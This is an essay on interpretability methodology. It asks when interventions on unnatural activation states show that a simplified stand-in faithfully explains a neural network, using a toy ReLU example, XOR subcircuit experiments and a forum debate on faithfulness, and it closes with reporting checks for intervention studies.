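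Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recall a case of the same kind: Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who in the early 1900s seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In an ordinary performance, Hans would have tapped the same number whether he was calculating or reading the questioner's posture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst told these explanations apart by having people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed.

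A small change from a natural state can be enough to distinguish a stand-in from the network. Starting from (1,1), raising $b$ by 0.1 raises the outputs of the network and the product by 0.1 but doesn't change the output of the stand-in $a$. The product has the same slopes as the network at both natural states, so it would also satisfy Olah's penalty on differences between Jacobians. Distinguishing the product from the network requires a larger change.

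### The case against them

At (2,0), the network outputs 1 and both stand-ins are wrong. This may not count against the product. Training adjusts a network's outputs on the states that its training text produces, and (2,0) is not one of them. Another training run might have produced a network that computes the smaller of $a$ and $b$. That network would behave identically on all ordinary text, but it would output 0 at (2,0), as the product does. The mismatch at (2,0) refutes the claim that the network multiplies, but not the claim that it responds when Rome and Italy are both present, because for that claim the output at (2,0) is an accident of training.

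Distance from the natural states doesn't tell us how much weight a result deserves either. The state (0.5, 0.5) lies between the two natural states and is closer to them than (1,0) is, yet both stand-ins fail there. The product matches the network exactly at (1,100), which is much farther away, and wherever else one coordinate is 1 and the other isn't negative. A researcher who started from (1,1) and varied one coordinate at a time could keep finding agreement at any distance without noticing that the formula was wrong.

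*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation with the further argument that pushing a network into implausible states should harm its performance much more often than help it. Testing a circuit in such states is therefore unlikely to make it look better than it is, but may make it look worse. The paper also checks that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance.

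This asymmetry is plausible when the replacement values are unrelated to the outcome. It is much weaker when researchers search for an intervention that succeeds, as in DAS, or pick the best-scoring circuit out of many, because a search can find the rare unnatural state that helps. The argument also doesn't cover backup units that only ablation activates, since these keep performance high for the wrong reason.

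### Agreement that comes for free

Some agreement on unnatural states is nearly worthless because a bad stand-in would also have achieved it.

The most common reason that the original and replacement models agree on unnatural states is that they share unmodified layers. Suppose the final score is $5c + \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $c$ is a third coordinate that bypasses the ReLU step. If a researcher raises $c$ by 3, the score rises by 15 in the original and in any model that replaces only the ReLU step, even one that replaces it with zero. Any other change that enters after the replaced part also has the same effect in both models. To find out how much of the agreement is due to the replacement, researchers can rerun the test with a constant in its place.

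Error terms can also make a constant look like a good replacement. If a stand-in always outputs 0, adding back its error at (1,1) makes it always output 1. It then matches the network at (1,1) and also at (2,0), a state where both serious candidates fail. A match at a single unusual state is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should look at how the output changes over a range of states.

Freezing attention in both models hides any disagreement about where later heads would attend after the change.

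Finally, the output may barely change around the tested state. The network outputs 0 wherever $a + b$ is at most 1, so near (0,0) it agrees with a stand-in that always outputs 0. The activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that small changes often have little effect in real models too. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring agreement only where the original's output changes noticeably, or by dividing the mismatch by the size of that change, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their perturbation tests.

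### What each result implies for four claims

A fidelity score depends on which interventions researchers average over. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and points out that changing either distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, a test replaces each coordinate, with probability $p$, by its value from a second run. When this test is applied to the Rome-and-Italy network, with both runs drawn at random from the two natural states, the stand-in $a$ is wrong in a fraction $p(1-p)/2$ of tests, so its fidelity is 95.5% at $p = 0.1$ and 87.5% at $p = 0.5$. The product scores 100% at any $p$, because these swaps never produce a state like (2,0).

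*The stand-in predicts outputs on ordinary inputs.* Natural states test this claim directly. Agreement on a representative sample supports it, and disagreement counts against it in proportion to how often it occurs. Both stand-ins pass, and their failure at (2,0) doesn't matter for this claim. Success on unnatural states also couldn't make up for failures on ordinary text. However, a state missing from the sample may still be natural. For example, a text about Rome, Georgia, might produce (1,0), and the stand-in $a$ would then fail on ordinary input. A replacement model that runs on its own outputs also creates unnatural states even on ordinary prompts, so its responses to those states affect its accuracy.

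Agreement on natural states is weak evidence that the stand-in uses the same mechanism. Šekrst and Geld observe that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in the tests. Disagreement on natural states shows that the stand-in is inaccurate, but it may still follow the right steps with slightly wrong numbers. Unnatural states are more useful here. The mismatch at (1,0) rules out the claim that the network copies $a$. The match there supports the claim that the network needs both coordinates, but doesn't establish that it multiplies them.

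Agreement is more convincing if the prediction comes from the stand-in and the result from the original network. Šekrst and Geld discuss a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph from a replacement model showed a "Texas" feature becoming active as an intermediate step towards "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A stand-in that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. But as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, the researchers were still manipulating the transcoder's features, so the test isn't fully independent of the stand-in.

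Agreement can also come from the map used to translate between the two models, rather than from a similarity between the models themselves. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align a network with any causal hypothesis. If such a map exists for every hypothesis, finding one is not evidence for any particular one.

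Showing that a component has a causal role requires an intervention. On natural states, $a$ and $b$ both rise and fall with the output, so observation can't show whether either matters. If the output were sometimes 1 while $a$ was 0, observation would show that $a$ isn't always needed. Setting $a$ to 0 at (1,1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, but setting $a$ to 1 at (0,0) does nothing because $b$ is still 0. So $a$ is necessary for the output but not sufficient.

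According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

An effect on an unnatural state proves that the component *can* influence the output. That influence may run through a hidden pathway, so further evidence is needed to show that the component normally influences the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz apply this to steering, whose success is commonly taken to support the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Based on their patching results, they argue that successful steering alone doesn't show what the network represents.

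When the claim is that an intervention will work in use, the altered states are the ordinary operating conditions. Suppose a developer plans to add 1 to $a$ on every input. The natural states become (1,0) and (2,1), where the network outputs 0 and 2, as the product predicts. If the developer adds 2 instead, the states become (2,0) and (3,1), and the product is wrong about the first. Agreement without any intervention doesn't show at which strengths the product is accurate, and disagreement at strengths that nobody will use doesn't matter.

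The developer can also skip the stand-in and measure the intervention in the original network, at the intended strength and on the intended inputs. An intervention can pass this test without anyone understanding why it works, which is risky. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use. The network's own route would then still be in place, and the behaviour might return in a context the developer didn't test.

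### Subcircuits with equal scores

In the forum series *Which Circuit is it?* (2026), the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions tested whether interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary inputs equally well. The experiment used a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR (the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1). The network is small enough to try every subcircuit, meaning every way of keeping some neurons and connections and deleting the others. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four input combinations.

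The two leading candidates were numbers 34 and 44. Adding noise to the inputs didn't settle which was better, and neither did scaling them up, for example from (0,1) to (0,10). The author then intervened on the neurons themselves:

| Neurons changed | Values in the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 tracks the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
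| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | All subcircuits fail |

The extreme values were the least useful. Most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons apply the tanh function, which flattens out far from zero: tanh(3) is already 0.995, and tanh(30) is practically 1. Once a neuron's input is that large, its exact value hardly matters, so this is a case of agreement where the output is flat.

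The author takes the failures as a sign that neurons outside a subcircuit can still influence the answer. In the full network, they can do so under extreme interventions. But this counts against a subcircuit as an explanation of ordinary behaviour only if those neurons also influence the answer at values they normally take, and both candidates passed in that range.

A later entry, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both necessity and sufficiency. Subcircuit 34 ranked above the others only in two further tests, which measured the causal effect of everything outside the subcircuit. Even in those tests, versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections remained tied.

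These results come from one very small network, so they may not carry over to language models. But they fit the Rome-and-Italy example, in which combining real values from two runs, as in (1,0), was more informative than using a value that occurs in no run, as in (2,0).

### Is faithfulness just generalisation?

If two models agree on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, it isn't clear what else faithfulness could require. Readers and authors debated this in the comments on the forum version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. In that paper, the cross-layer transcoder matched a toy network's output on all 16 possible inputs but skipped the network's intermediate step. One commenter asked for an input on which the two models' outputs differ greatly, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter argued that "faithfulness is really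 about OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization".

Georg Lange, replying for the authors, liked the idea of the test but considered faithfulness a stronger claim than agreement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, however unusual, and still use different circuits. The commenter answered that the definition of faithfulness didn't matter much, and that unfaithfulness was a concern only where it led to wrong predictions about unusual cases.

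Failing the suggested test wouldn't by itself prove that the cross-layer transcoder had skipped a step. The toy network's second layer uses the Rome-and-Italy formula again, $\text{ReLU}(s + t - 1)$, where $s$ is 1 if the first two inputs differ and $t$ is 1 if the last two differ. With the inputs (2, −2, 0, 0), the first layer gives $s = 3$ and $t = 0$, so the network outputs 2. This departs from the logical rule the network was built to compute, because the last two inputs are equal. A stand-in that followed the rule in the correct two steps would therefore fail the test too.

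Lange's example shows that unusual internal states can distinguish mechanisms that unusual inputs can't. If 12 × 15 is computed by adding 12 repeatedly, the running total is 36 after three additions, and resetting it to zero then changes the answer from 180 to 144. The school method has no such total. It adds 60 and 120, so deleting the 60 gives 120. If predictions about internal changes count, Lange's position and the commenter's are close, because different mechanisms will usually lead to different predictions for some internal change. The commenter's weaker standard is enough for a developer who will only vary the inputs, but Lange's is the right one for anyone who plans to edit the network or check whether it carries out a particular step.

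### What to report with an intervention

Six checks would let readers judge which of these claims an experiment supports.

- *Distance from natural states.* Researchers should report it beside a natural baseline, both overall and along the altered direction. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a result describes the network's usual range. The distance doesn't settle whether the result is misleading, as (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 100) show.

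- *A control of equal size.* The effect should exceed that of equally long changes that follow natural variation, since any large push can be disruptive. A learned direction needs a tougher control, because the search itself can produce an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that DAS finds effects even in networks that have only just been initialised. The CausalGym benchmark therefore subtracts the score that a method gets when it trains on arbitrary labels. After this subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

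- *Effect against strength.* Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15. A single result at that strength can hide a threshold. If a researcher raises $a$ from (0,0), the network doesn't respond until $a$ passes 1, and a report that gave only the result at $a = 2$ would suggest that $a$ influences the output throughout.

- *Whole-state patching as a reference.* This shows how much of a learned effect the network itself produces at that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also repeating the learned patch with attention frozen, and the whole check takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair. In one sentence, about a doctor and a vaccination, a learned patch at the word "very" had 49% of the effect of changing the whole input, while the whole state had at most about 4%. Freezing attention removed only 12% of the learned effect, so attention wasn't the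 main cause. The reference can miss effects that need three or more regions at once.

- *Several contexts.* A side effect may appear only in some contexts, so researchers should report the worst results as well as the average. By a bound that Asiaee uses, estimating an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly drawn tests, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. These figures assume that researchers fix the number in advance. Stopping as soon as the score looks good requires wider intervals, and an average over cases that researchers picked because they expected failures needs reweighting.

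- *A natural input that produces the same change.* If a text about Rome, Georgia, puts the network in a state close to (1,0) and the output is again 0, the patched result also describes ordinary behaviour. The match needn't be exact. What matters is that the same units become active, or attention moves in the same way, with the same effect on the output. Failing to find such an input proves little, because the search may have missed it. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can ever open the routes that their learned patches use. If they can, those routes are part of how the network may behave on real text, and not only a product of the patch.
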